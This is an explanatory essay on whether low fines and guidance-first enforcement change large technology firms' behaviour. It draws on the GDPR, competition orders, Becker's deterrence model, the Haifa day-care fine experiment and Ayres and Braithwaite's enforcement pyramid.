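# Do small fines and guidance-first regulation change how large technology firms behave?

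## What a low-penalty, guidance-first regime is

In guidance-first regulation, a regulator advises, warns and negotiates with firms before it penalises them. Some regulators choose this approach, and others are required by statute to follow it. Lawmakers often use it for new technology, where the rules are broad, the firms know more about their products than the officials do, and nobody has yet worked out what compliance looks like. Many of these laws also carry fines that are small relative to the income of a company like Google or Apple.

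Regulators disagree about whether such laws change what large technology firms do. John Edwards, as head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, argued in 2024 that even huge fines have little effect on Big Tech's behaviour and tie regulators up in court for years. His predecessor, Elizabeth Denham, warned that smaller UK companies had started to think "there's no fines coming our way", as Figueiredo (2024) reported in *EU's huge Big Tech GDPR fines don't pack punch*.

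Critics of small fines can point to the years before 2018, when France's data protection authority, the CNIL, could fine a company at most 150,000 euros. In 2014 it fined Google the maximum. Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, put the fine at 0.0003% of Google's global turnover and called it "pocket money". Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas (2021) recount the episode in *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice* and think such low ceilings are arguably one reason American technology giants did not comply.

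### The tools

A law can set its maximum fine as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the maximum is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For breaches of EU competition law, it is 10% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Fines*.

The expected penalty is a better guide than the maximum fine to what a firm will probably pay. It is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, reduced for delay. For example, a firm with a one-in-ten chance of paying a 20 million euro fine five years from now has an expected penalty of 2 million euros before any allowance for delay, or about 1.4 million if it can earn 8% a year on the money in the meantime. Delays can be nearly that long. The ICO fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5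 million in 2022, and in February 2026 the two sides were still waiting for a hearing at the Court of Appeal, according to *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026* (Edwards, 2026).

Guidance is a regulator's published account of what it thinks the law requires. A warning letter goes to one firm and names the breach that the regulator suspects. Article 58 of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) uses "warning" more narrowly, for data processing that a firm intends but has not yet carried out; a firm that has already broken the rules gets a "reprimand". The same article also lists orders, bans on processing, and fines, so a European data protection authority can choose between soft and hard tools in each case.

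A grace period is a period after a duty begins to apply when the regulator does not or cannot fine. The CNIL chose to give one for its cookie rules, and it ended in March 2021. The EU's AI Act set one in the statute. Providers of the most advanced AI models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce their duties until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

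A cure period, by contrast, starts with a warning to a particular firm, which then has a fixed time to fix the breach and avoid a penalty. Under Section 541.154 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code (2023), part of the state's privacy law, the attorney general must give a firm 30 days' notice and cannot sue if the firm fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix in writing. Texas's newer AI law allows 60 days, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA key provisions of Texas new artificial intelligence governance act*. A grace period ends for all firms on one date, but a new cure period starts with each notice unless lawmakers abolish the provision. Five American states set theirs to expire between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025).

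A firm under investigation can also offer commitments, which are promises that end the case, usually without a finding of breach. When the European Commission makes these promises legally binding under EU competition law, it does not fine the firm or decide whether it broke the law. In its contribution to the OECD's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022), the Commission counted 25 decisions since 2012 on the abuse of a dominant market position, 12 of which rested on commitments. It likes commitments for their speed, but concedes that a decision finding a breach sets a firmer precedent and may deter more.

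A binding order legally requires a firm to do or stop something specific, whereas a fine penalises past conduct. Regulators often attach a periodic penalty to the order, a sum that falls due for each day or week the firm disobeys. EU competition law allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover for each day of disobedience, and their stated purpose is "to compel" (*Article 24 Periodic penalty payments*, reproduced by Better Regulation). A periodic penalty stops growing on the day the firm obeys, whereas later good behaviour does not reduce a fine that has already been set.

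### Low penalties and soft procedure

The size of a penalty and the manner of enforcement are separate choices, although writers on technology law often treat them as one. Some regimes have low penalties without guidance-first enforcement, and vice versa.

| | Soft procedure (advice, dialogue, time to comply) | Hard procedure (a formal decision or order that the firm must obey) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low penalty** | South Korea's AI Basic Act: fines of at most 30 million won | The Dutch order to Apple over dating apps: 5 million euros a week, 50 million at most |
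| **High penalty** | The GDPR as regulators have often enforced it: up to 4% of turnover | EU competition law: up to 10% of turnover, plus daily penalties |

South Korea's AI law combines low penalties with lenient enforcement. Firms are fined only if they ignore a corrective order, and the fines are at most about 20,000 dollars, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

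The GDPR is the reverse of the Dutch order, since it combines large potential fines with a guidance-first procedure. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, explain to American lawyers that talking to the regulator is a routine part of compliance in Europe, whereas in the United States it usually means that enforcement has begun. The procedure could be even softer for the largest firms. One national authority leads each company's cross-border cases, and for most of the American giants that authority is Ireland's. Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas complained that by early 2021 it had not acted against them. The Commission's AI Office has started similarly. It can now fine the providers of advanced models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but it describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice".

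In the Dutch case, the competition regulator, ACM (the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets), told Apple in 2021 to let dating apps choose their own payment systems or owe 5 million euros a week, up to 50 million. Apple's sales that year were about 366 billion dollars, so the maximum penalty equaled less than two hours of sales. The penalty was small, but it was tied to a specific instruction and grew each week Apple didn't comply. Apple changed its terms in 2022, after the total had reached the cap.

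The other three cells of the table provide only limited evidence about low-penalty, guidance-first regimes. If years of friendly dialogue under the GDPR achieved little, that is evidence about soft procedure, not small fines. If Apple gave way over 50 million euros, that is some evidence that a small penalty can work when backed by an order, but no evidence that it would work when the regulator has only issued guidance.

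### Three levels of change

The question of whether a firm changed has more than one answer, as cookie consent banners illustrate. These pop-ups ask website visitors whether they accept cookies, small files that let the site or its advertising partners recognise the same browser later. EU law requires a site to get consent before storing cookies that it does not need to function.

A site that has been tracking everybody can respond with a formal change, meaning a new document, notice or policy that need not affect the product. For example, it can rewrite its privacy policy, or add a banner whose only button is "accept" and still load the same cookies. Hoofnagle and colleagues predicted that the companies most exposed to the GDPR would begin with "superficially acceptable practices". Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived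 copies of European websites and found that accept-only banners became more common between September 2018 and March 2019, just after the law took effect.

A product change is one that users can see or outsiders can test. For example, a site might add a "reject" button and hold back its tracking cookies until the visitor answers. Among the 2,479 sites in the archive that had a cookie banner throughout, the share with both "accept" and "reject" buttons rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024.

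Even a banner with a reject button may not stop tracking. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that many sites keep collecting data after the visitor refuses. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) shows that once a visitor has accepted a tracker's cookie on one site, the browser keeps sending it to that tracker from other sites, before the visitor has responded to their banners. Outsiders can detect both problems only by recording the traffic, because the banner looks the same either way.

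A costly change gives up revenue, speed or control. Here the site actually stops tracking people who refuse, and accepts less advertising income from them. Whether a change is costly also depends on the firm. A large advertising platform may lose a lot by adding a reject button, while a site that sells no advertising loses almost nothing. The levels don't measure compliance, because some laws require only a published document, and a formal change fully satisfies those laws.

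### What good evidence looks like

Evidence that meets a reasonable standard is scarce. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found little or no empirical work that tested the GDPR against its own stated objectives. Before the GDPR took effect, Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2015) that data protection law seemed to have some effect, but that causation was hard to prove.

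Above all, a study needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, counted the trackers on 294 publishers' websites from May 2017 to December 2019. After the GDPR, the number rose more for publishers outside the law's reach than for those under it, though a simple before-and-after count would make the law look like a failure because both groups' numbers rose. They subtracted the rise in the first group, the control group, from the rise in the second (a method called difference-in-differences) and concluded that the law had removed about four trackers per publisher, or 14.79%. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. If publishers in the control group also trimmed their trackers because of the GDPR, perhaps because they shared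 suppliers with European publishers, the true effect was larger. The effect on advertising trackers, where a costly change would show up, was limited.

Someone other than the firm should also do the measuring. Dimova and colleagues needed no cooperation from the 11,364 websites they studied, and no website could change its behavior for the test. But independent measurements can still be wrong. The researchers' software caught only about half of the banners that a manual check found, so the trend over six years is more trustworthy than the percentage for any single year.

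Researchers then have to check later whether the change lasted. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors fell by 15% for EU residents in the week after enforcement of the GDPR began. Miller and colleagues note that studies of the early period, including this one, found a rebound after the first months. A study that stopped in June 2018 would have missed it. Interpreting the rebound also requires the comparison group, because if tracking was growing everywhere, a site could return to its old level and still track less than it would have without the law.

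Official records can also mislead, partly because regulators assess their own campaigns. In December 2025 the ICO (2025) announced that 979 of the UK's top 1,000 websites had passed its cookie checks. Of these, 415 passed without any intervention. Of the 585 that first failed, 564 improved after the ICO sent letters, opened investigations and, in 17 cases, issued preliminary enforcement notices. That rate is impressive, and it reflects tested changes to the sites. But the ICO didn't estimate how many would have improved without a letter, and each result holds only for the day of the most recent test. The ICO itself warned that sites might "revert" once they thought nobody was looking. A web agency's later test found that most of the UK's biggest brands had banners that blocked nothing, according to Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*. Such agencies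 have an interest in finding faults, so this is weak evidence, but the two results differ enough to leave the level of compliance uncertain.

Only detected breaches enter the record. The ICO received over 40,000 data protection complaints in 2024/25 and 66,000 in 2025/26 by late February, and Edwards said he would not increase the resources for handling them at the same rate. A fall in a regulator's case count may mean that firms are behaving better or that officials are opening fewer cases.

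Firms are also often subject to several laws at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed their behavior. In March 2026 ACM postponed the part of its Apple order that concerns commissions, because the European Commission was discussing Apple's fees with the company under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. If Apple lowers those fees, the Dutch order, the European negotiation and a pending court appeal could each be part of the cause.

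### Who holds which view

The idea that firms treat a small fine as a cost of doing business goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled offenders as people who weigh their gain against the size and likelihood of the punishment. Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas follow this view in calling for truly dissuasive fines. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the standard case for starting with advice and holding heavier penalties in reserve in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Edwards, a practitioner who speaks of using the "whole spectrum of regulatory tools", takes roughly the same approach. The view that binding orders matter more than fines or advice has no founding text of similar standing. It fits most naturally with competition enforcement, where ACM attributed Apple's new terms for dating apps to an order backed by periodic penalties.

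## The case that small fines become a price

Deterrence theorists argue that large companies go on breaking a law after a regulator has fined them because it is profitable. If a firm earns more from a practice than it expects to lose in fines, it can treat the fines as a running cost, as a delivery company treats parking tickets. In effect, the fines become a fee for continuing the practice, though the regulator intends them as punishment.

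### Becker's condition

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Becker meant the model to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and other white-collar crime, so it extends easily to companies.

If an offender gains Y from an offence and faces a probability p of a punishment that costs him f, his average gain is Y − pf. If he is neutral about risk, he offends when Y is larger than pf. Applied to a regulated firm, Becker's condition is that the firm complies when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from the breach.

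Becker himself called punishment a "price", without meaning it as a criticism. He was asking how many offences a society should tolerate, given that police and courts cost money. On his logic, if offenders pay for all the harm they do, they will commit only the offences that gain them more than they harm everyone else. But he also noted that if the only aim is to deter, the punishment has to exceed the offender's gain. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, and European lawmakers did not intend to let firms pay to breach it, so their fines should be judged against the firm's gain.

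### A worked example

Suppose a platform earns 400 million euros a year from an unlawful practice, and a regulator fines it 200 million. The fine has a 50% chance of surviving the appeals, and the platform would pay it five years after the practice began. The platform discounts future money at 10% a year, so a euro due in five years is worth about 62 cents today.

The expected penalty is then 0.5 × 200 million × 0.62, or about 62 million euros in today's money. Five years of gains, discounted in the same way, are worth about 1.5 billion. The practice brings in roughly 24 times the expected penalty, and the fine would have to be near 4.9 billion to deter the firm.

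The fine that just cancels the gain is (G/p) × ((1 + r)^T − 1)/r, where G is the yearly gain, p the chance of paying, r the discount rate and T the delay in years. The table applies this formula to the same practice.

| Chance that the firm has to pay | Payment after 1 year | Payment after 2 years | Payment after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 billion euros | 8.4 billion | 24.4 billion |
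| 50% | 0.8 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.9 billion |
| 100% | 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion | 2.4 billion |

In the original example, delay matters more than probability. Making the fine certain halves the fine needed, while cutting the delay from five years to one divides it by six. Most of the reduction from a shorter delay comes from fewer years of profit, not from discounting. If the practice had earned 400 million only once, at the end of the first year, waiting until year five would raise the fine needed by 46%.

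When firms are unlikely to pay, making payment more certain matters more than speed. A regulator that collects one fine in ten could deter with a fine a tenth the size if payment were certain, which is a bigger gain than finishing its cases four years sooner. So a regulator that usually wins but takes years should work on speed, and one that rarely catches anybody should work on detection. Neither improvement alone would make the 200 million fine a deterrent, because it would have to be both certain and imposed within about six months.

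Few laws allow a fine of 4.9 billion euros. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, calculate that the GDPR's maximum fine for Meta, 4% of its 2023 revenue, is 5.4 billion dollars. That is about 5 billion euros, so the GDPR could just about deter the practice in the example, but only if a regulator imposed almost the maximum on one of the world's largest companies. The largest GDPR fine in their paper is 1.2 billion euros.

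Walter Zhang, a marketing scholar at the Wharton School, makes a similar calculation from real sales data in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025). He used an experiment covering 176,961 households, in which a retailer mailed a 10-dollar coupon to some chosen at random, to compare two ways of deciding who should get one. A neural network earned an expected 3.03 dollars per customer. A rule simple enough to state in a sentence, which he argues would satisfy the GDPR's "right to explanation", earned 2.80. The difference comes to 2.3 million dollars for a firm with 10 million customers. Zhang assumed a fine of 20 million with a 10% chance of enforcement, which is an expected penalty of 2 million, so on those numbers the firm does slightly better by breaking the law.

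The two figures are close, but they cover different periods. The 2.3 million is the cost of a single month's promotion. Zhang puts the cost of a year of monthly promotions at 27.6 million, so complying for a year would cost the retailer more than the whole fine, even if the fine were certain. But the 10% enforcement rate is his assumption, lawyers still dispute what the right to explanation requires, and the difference in profit between the neural network and a rule of about three conditions was not statistically significant. The calculation shows how easily a fine of this size can cost a mid-sized retailer less than complying, but it isn't evidence that any retailer chose to risk the fine.

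### The day-care study

Critics of small fines often cite *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and the contract specified no consequence for late pickup. The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about 2.70 dollars) per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

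Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups each per week. The average was about 16 while the fine was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after its removal. In the four control centres, the average fell from 10 to about 8 over the same months.

This result partly contradicts Becker's model. The model predicts that a fine smaller than the gain will leave most offenders offending, but also that any fine will deter a few of them, so it cannot explain why lateness doubled.

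Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. They had not known what the centre would do to someone who was always late, and it might have been something serious, such as expelling the child. They inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the centre cancelled it. The second is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's staying late. They had thought of it as generosity that they should not take advantage of, but once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked.

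The explanation from manners applies poorly to corporations, because an advertising division does not hold back out of consideration for the regulator. There is some evidence about organisations, though, from Norway, where some hospitals charged the owners of long-term care institutions when patients stayed in hospital beds longer than necessary. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2010) uses changes in the catchment areas of two large hospitals, which moved some care providers from a hospital that charged to one that did not, and others in the opposite direction. Unnecessary stays fell among providers that stopped facing fines and rose among those that started facing them. But care institutions have a sense of duty towards patients that a fine can displace, and it is doubtful that an advertising business feels much duty towards the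 people it tracks.

The information-based explanation carries over better. A company facing a new law may hold back because it doesn't know how severe the regulator will be. A trivially small first fine removes that uncertainty, and so does a statute with a tiny maximum. If this is right, a weak law could deter less than a vague threat of a strong one.

The day-care result has limits even for parents. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected that a large enough fine would work. In a later online survey that posed the day-care choice, fines reduced lateness, and respondents returned to their earlier answers once the fine was gone. A survey answer has lower stakes than a real late pickup, so the survey does not refute the field experiment, but it makes the doubling of late pickups a poor basis for predictions about Google. Becker's argument is enough to support the claim that a fine below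 the gain will not stop a profitable practice.

### Who makes the argument about technology firms

Rohit Chopra made the most careful version of the case as a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. In 2019 the FTC voted three to two to settle with Facebook for 5 billion dollars over breaches of an earlier privacy order. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) wrote that "Breaking the law has to be riskier than following it." He complained that the majority cited no analysis of Facebook's gains from its violations, whereas in a 2012 case the agency had made Google pay more than five times its gains. He also objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect, as long as it documented its decisions. Common Dreams (2019) quotes his broader point that the agency cannot claim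 victory when companies pay and "still turn a profit while keeping their business model intact".

Campaigners tend to compare the fine with the company's size. In the Benton Institute's *Reactions to FTC's $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations*, Gaurav Laroia of the advocacy group Free Press called the $5 billion fine one month's worth of Facebook's earnings. That is true of revenue, but Facebook's 2018 profit was about $22 billion, so the fine equaled closer to three months of profit. The Firewall, which campaigns against Big Tech, made the same complaint in November 2026 in *Voor Meta zijn miljoenenboetes een vaste kostenpost* ("For Meta, fines in the millions are a fixed expense") and concluded that it should seek a ban instead of money.

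Trade journalists make similar comparisons. ITPro's *Do Big Tech fines make a difference?* compares an 8 million euro French fine for Apple's cookie practices with Apple's 2022 revenue of 394 billion dollars. The fine equals less than twelve minutes of sales.

Comparing a fine with a company's turnover doesn't show that the fine was too small. Becker's condition depends on the gain from the particular breach, and a company with enormous sales may earn very little from one badly designed cookie banner. A fine of 1% of revenue could far exceed the gain from that banner but be tiny next to the gain from a practice at the centre of the business. Chopra was right to ask for the gain from the violations, but he didn't have that figure either. Outsiders rarely do, because the firm holds the data. So most claims that a particular fine was "just a cost of doing business" are plausible inferences from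 the firm's later conduct rather than from a measured gain.

### Certainty and severity

Judges and police officers often say that the chance of punishment deters more than its size. In Becker's 1968 model, a 10% rise in the probability of punishment and a 10% rise in the fine have the same effect on an offender who is neutral about risk. Offenders who respond more to probability must, in this model, enjoy taking risks. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes, based on data from American states, in which probability usually had the larger effect.

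Those offenders were burglars and robbers, so the evidence is a weak guide to companies, which may not have the same taste for risk. Shareholders with stakes in many companies can be fairly neutral about the risk that one company will be fined. A cautious management would respond more to the severity of the fine.

A better argument for certainty doesn't depend on anybody's taste for risk. Some laws already have large maximum fines that regulators seldom use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example for India's data protection law. A firm saves 100 million rupees a year by neglecting its safeguards and risks a fine of 2.5 billion, plus 1 billion in lost reputation. If the combined chance of a breach and a sanction is 15%, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the saving. Even a 3% chance would be enough to make the firm comply. The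 fine is already big enough, so compliance depends on whether the regulator can detect breaches.

Deterrence theorists can accept the arithmetic and still argue for large fines. They can reply first that the result depends on the Indian firm saving little by breaking the law. The firm has to spend money on security, but it can keep selling the same product. An advertising company that has to stop tracking people loses the revenue that tracking brings in. If it earned more than 3.5 billion rupees a year by breaking the law, even certain detection would not deter it. The parents in Haifa knew they would have to pay, and they came late anyway. Fines alone cannot deter a profitable practice under a law like South Korea's, where the maximum is about 20,000 dollars, however good the inspectors are.

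Their second answer is that detecting violations is expensive and raising a fine is cheap. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, held that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be, and Becker agreed for cases where the probability is fixed. Meta's recent settlement in the United States fits this reasoning. *Big Tech's regulatory reckoning crosses the Atlantic* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to 17.1 billion dollars to settle child-safety claims by 51 state and territory attorneys general, which exceeds the total of a decade of European fines on American technology companies. A jury could have awarded as much as 1.4 trillion dollars. A risk-neutral firm would accept the 17.1 billion if it thought the chance of the full award was above 1.2%.

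So a remote threat can lead a company to pay a great deal of money. But Meta was paying to end a case about things it had allegedly already done, and the same threat had not kept it out of court. The settlement still needs a judge's approval, and part of the sum depends on whether other platforms join. The Irish Times headlined a 2026 article *Make no mistake, US settlement is a win for Meta*.

Raising fines can make punishment less certain, which the simple formula leaves out. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Technology firms can produce the same effect with appeals. A company will spend far more on lawyers to fight a fine of 4 billion than one of 4 million, and Edwards complained that huge fines tie regulators up in court for years. In the worked example, doubling the fine from 4.9 to 9.8 billion would not deter the firm if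 collection took ten years instead of five, because the firm would earn another five years of profit and the necessary fine would rise to about 12.7 billion.

Comparing whole regimes might settle how much the severity of penalties matters, but good comparisons are hard to find. Park and Hastings compared the payment card industry's security standard, which has small penalties, with European and American data laws. Only 32.4% of organisations fully complied with the card standard in 2022, against an estimated 87% for the GDPR. But they estimated the GDPR figure from the number of fines, treating fewer fines as better compliance. A regulator that never fined anybody would score 100% by this method, so the result can't be used to show that larger fines work.

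### Reputation

Firms also comply to protect their reputation, so a small fine could still deter if the bad publicity hurts a firm more than the fine. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an advertising network that the public has criticised. Website publishers may become reluctant to work with it, and losing them could hurt more than a fine.

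A deterrence theorist adds the lost reputation to the fine, as the Indian calculation does. The condition for deterrence stays the same, and the dispute is then about the size of the loss, which looks small for the biggest platforms. According to ITPro, Meta was fined more than 2 billion euros under GDPR over five years, yet its revenue in the third quarter of 2023 was 34 billion dollars, up 23% on 2022. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook's share price rose when news of the 5 billion dollar fine leaked.

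The share price is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors had known about the investigation for more than a year, and some may have feared something worse than a fine, such as limits on how Facebook could use data. If so, the price rose because the settlement removed that fear, much as the day-care fine showed parents that the penalty was tolerable. Meta's revenue is better evidence, since advertisers and users had years in which to leave. For a small advertising network whose customers can easily switch to a rival, publicity may provide much of the deterrence that fines cannot.

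### Managers

In Becker's model, the offender bears the punishment for his own decision, whereas in a company managers decide and shareholders pay the fine. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may approve a practice that will lead to a fine in five years, when somebody else will be running the division, so even a fine that exceeds the company's gain might fail to deter. But an executive who would lose their job over a scandal may be more careful than the shareholders would like.

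Deterrence theorists would punish the people who make the decisions. Becker's model allows for this, since he converts every punishment, including prison, into the sum of money that the offender would consider equally bad. Chopra applied the same reasoning to Facebook. He pointed out that its officers and directors had a legal duty to make the company obey the earlier order, and he called the immunity they received in the settlement "a giveaway". Mark Zuckerberg had unusual control over Facebook through shares with special voting rights, so he could almost certainly have changed its conduct.

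KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports Chopra's claim that Facebook was willing to pay more to keep Zuckerberg's testimony out of the investigation. The FTC spoke to Zuckerberg's lawyers but not to him, and he did not face personal charges. Agency officials defended the settlement by arguing that 5 billion dollars was more than they would have won in court. Both claims can be true, since Facebook could have paid more than a court would have awarded in order to protect its chief executive. A company might also pay extra just to avoid years of litigation, so the higher payment doesn't prove Chopra's point. But if he is right, the threat of questioning Zuckerberg under oath influenced Facebook in a way that a multibillion-dollar fine alone would not have.

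## The case for advice first and penalties in reserve

In Becker's model, an offender knows the law and weighs the gain from breaking it against the penalty. Supporters of guidance-first regulation think only some firms behave this way, and that a regulator who treats every firm as a calculating offender wastes money and antagonises firms that would have cooperated. They still want heavy penalties, but only for firms that ignore advice.

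### Why firms break rules

Researchers who interviewed American regulators and executives in the late 1970s heard three explanations for violations. Some firms calculate that breaking a rule is profitable. Others think the rule is unreasonable and resist it on principle. Others are willing to comply but break rules through incompetence. The researchers recommended deterrence for firms that calculate, negotiation for firms that disagree and education for firms that are incompetent. They warned that a heavy fine for an honest mistake can turn a willing firm into an opponent, and that patient explanation gives a calculating firm more time to profit.

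In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius groups online tracking companies by their intentions and their knowledge of the law. A well-meaning developer may add ready-made code to an app without realising that it lets an advertising network track the app's users. Guidance will probably fix that. A large firm that employs privacy lawyers and wants to comply needs neither guidance nor threats. But a firm with equally good lawyers that treats fines as a business risk learns nothing from guidance, and it will change only if the fines are large and there is a real chance it will have to pay them. For firms that neither know nor care about the law, such as foreign criminals running spyware, he suggests taking action against the European websites that let them distribute it.

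He warns that real firms mix these types. Still, the scheme suggests that guidance helps the largest technology firms least, because they can afford lawyers who know the law in detail. The exception is when a law's meaning is unsettled, because then even the best lawyers don't know what the regulator will accept.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) doubt that a regulator can tell in advance which firms will cooperate. Braithwaite had spent years watching inspectors in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and he found that the same executive could be ruthless about profit one month and conscientious the next. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive changes even where the authorities never prosecuted, and some told him they did so "because it is the law". He also met many managers who talked about responsibility and did nothing. He advised trying persuasion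 first with every firm, because it costs little and the firm's reaction shows what kind of firm it is, at least for now.

Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would always try to evade it. The other 75% would obey if they believed the government would punish the 5%. These figures were his impressions, not measurements, but they explain why supporters of advice also want penalties. If he was right, the main effect of penalties is to keep the 75% complying.

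### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's tools as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base. At a factory, for example, an inspector first points out the breach and asks the firm to fix it. If the firm doesn't, the regulator sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspended licence, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a step only when the firm fails to respond, and moves back down when the firm reforms. Most cases should end with persuasion, and very few should reach the top.

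Starting with advice saves money, since litigation takes up time that inspectors could spend inspecting. It also avoids a cycle in which firms look for loopholes and officials write ever more detailed rules to close them. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Ayres and Braithwaite describe coal mine safety directors who privately told an inspector about a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and showed him where to find the paperwork. A regulator that never punished anybody would probably hear less, because informants are partly protecting themselves. Information from insiders could matter a lot to technology regulators, who usually know far less about a product than the people who built it.

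The intermediate steps exist because a single drastic power is hard to use. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a television station off the air can't credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach, and neither could a regulator whose only penalty was to block a search engine that millions of people use every day. Rising penalties also discourage stalling. A firm that expects to negotiate has a reason to hold out, because delay postpones compliance and may win concessions. It loses that reason if the penalty grows while it waits.

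Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the penalties at the top of the enforcement pyramid, the less often a regulator should need them. They got the idea from a survey of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could close stations. Observers called the tribunal's style "regulation by raised eyebrows". But the survey couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency may also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it, and its enforcement record would look the same.

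### The game beneath the pyramid

The political scientist John Scholz showed in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) that cooperation can benefit even a firm with no sense of duty. He started from two air pollution cases in California. In one district, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the equipment the law required, and the firm cut emissions more, at lower cost. In another, the agency and a firm fought over a similar rule for years. Scholz used rough figures for these cases and invented the two remaining outcomes. Each cell gives the pollution removed per year, which the agency wants to maximise, and the firm's yearly cost.

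| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

If the two sides meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other side does. So they end up in a legal battle that removes 75 tons and costs the firm $3 million, although both would prefer to cooperate, which would remove 100 tons and cost the firm $2 million.

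Cooperation becomes possible when the firm and the agency expect to meet again every year and the agency plays "tit for tat". The agency starts out flexible, then each year is strict if the firm evaded the year before and flexible if it complied. Scholz estimated that a typical firm gives next year's costs about 80% of the weight of this year's. At that rate, complying every year costs the firm $10 million in present value, while evading every year costs $13 million, because one cheap year is followed by legal battles every year after that.

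The agency has to be willing to retaliate, because if it stays flexible no matter what, evading every year costs the firm only $5 million, half the cost of complying. It also has to forgive. Suppose the firm has evaded and the agency has turned strict. If the agency will relent after one year of good behaviour, going back to compliance costs the firm $12 million and continuing to evade costs $15 million, so the firm goes back. If the agency never relents, complying costs $20 million, and the firm has no reason to stop evading.

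Scholz's general condition is that *w*, the weight the firm gives to the next round, must exceed both (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*). The firm's payoffs from evading and complying are *t* and *r* with a flexible agency, and *p* and *s* with a strict one. Both fractions equal 0.5 here, well below 0.8. But *w* also falls if the firm doubts there will be a next round.

The tit-for-tat argument makes two assumptions that matter a great deal for technology firms. One is that each side learns at the end of every round what the other did. If the agency takes four years to notice and respond, evading costs the firm about $9.1 million while complying costs $10 million, so tit for tat stops working. Delay also weakens fines, as the last section showed, and large technology cases often take longer than four years.

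The other assumption is that fighting costs the firm more than complying does. If the legal battle in the table cost $1.5 million a year instead of $3 million, the firm would prefer a permanent battle to cooperation, whatever pattern of retaliation and forgiveness it faced. So a purely calculating firm will cooperate only if the penalties behind the advice are large enough, a point on which Scholz and Becker agree.

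### Evidence from pollution and workplace safety

The best field studies come from older kinds of regulation. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution in the United States cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants in the state reacted almost as strongly as the fined plant, which Shimshack and Ward attributed to the regulator's improved reputation. This fits Bowles's account. A regulator with little money can deter many firms with one fine, provided that the other firms hear about it and think they could be next.

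In the same study, financial penalties changed polluters' behaviour, but sanctions that cost them no money had no detectable effect. This weakens the case for the lower steps of the pyramid, though a warning may still help by making a later fine look fair.

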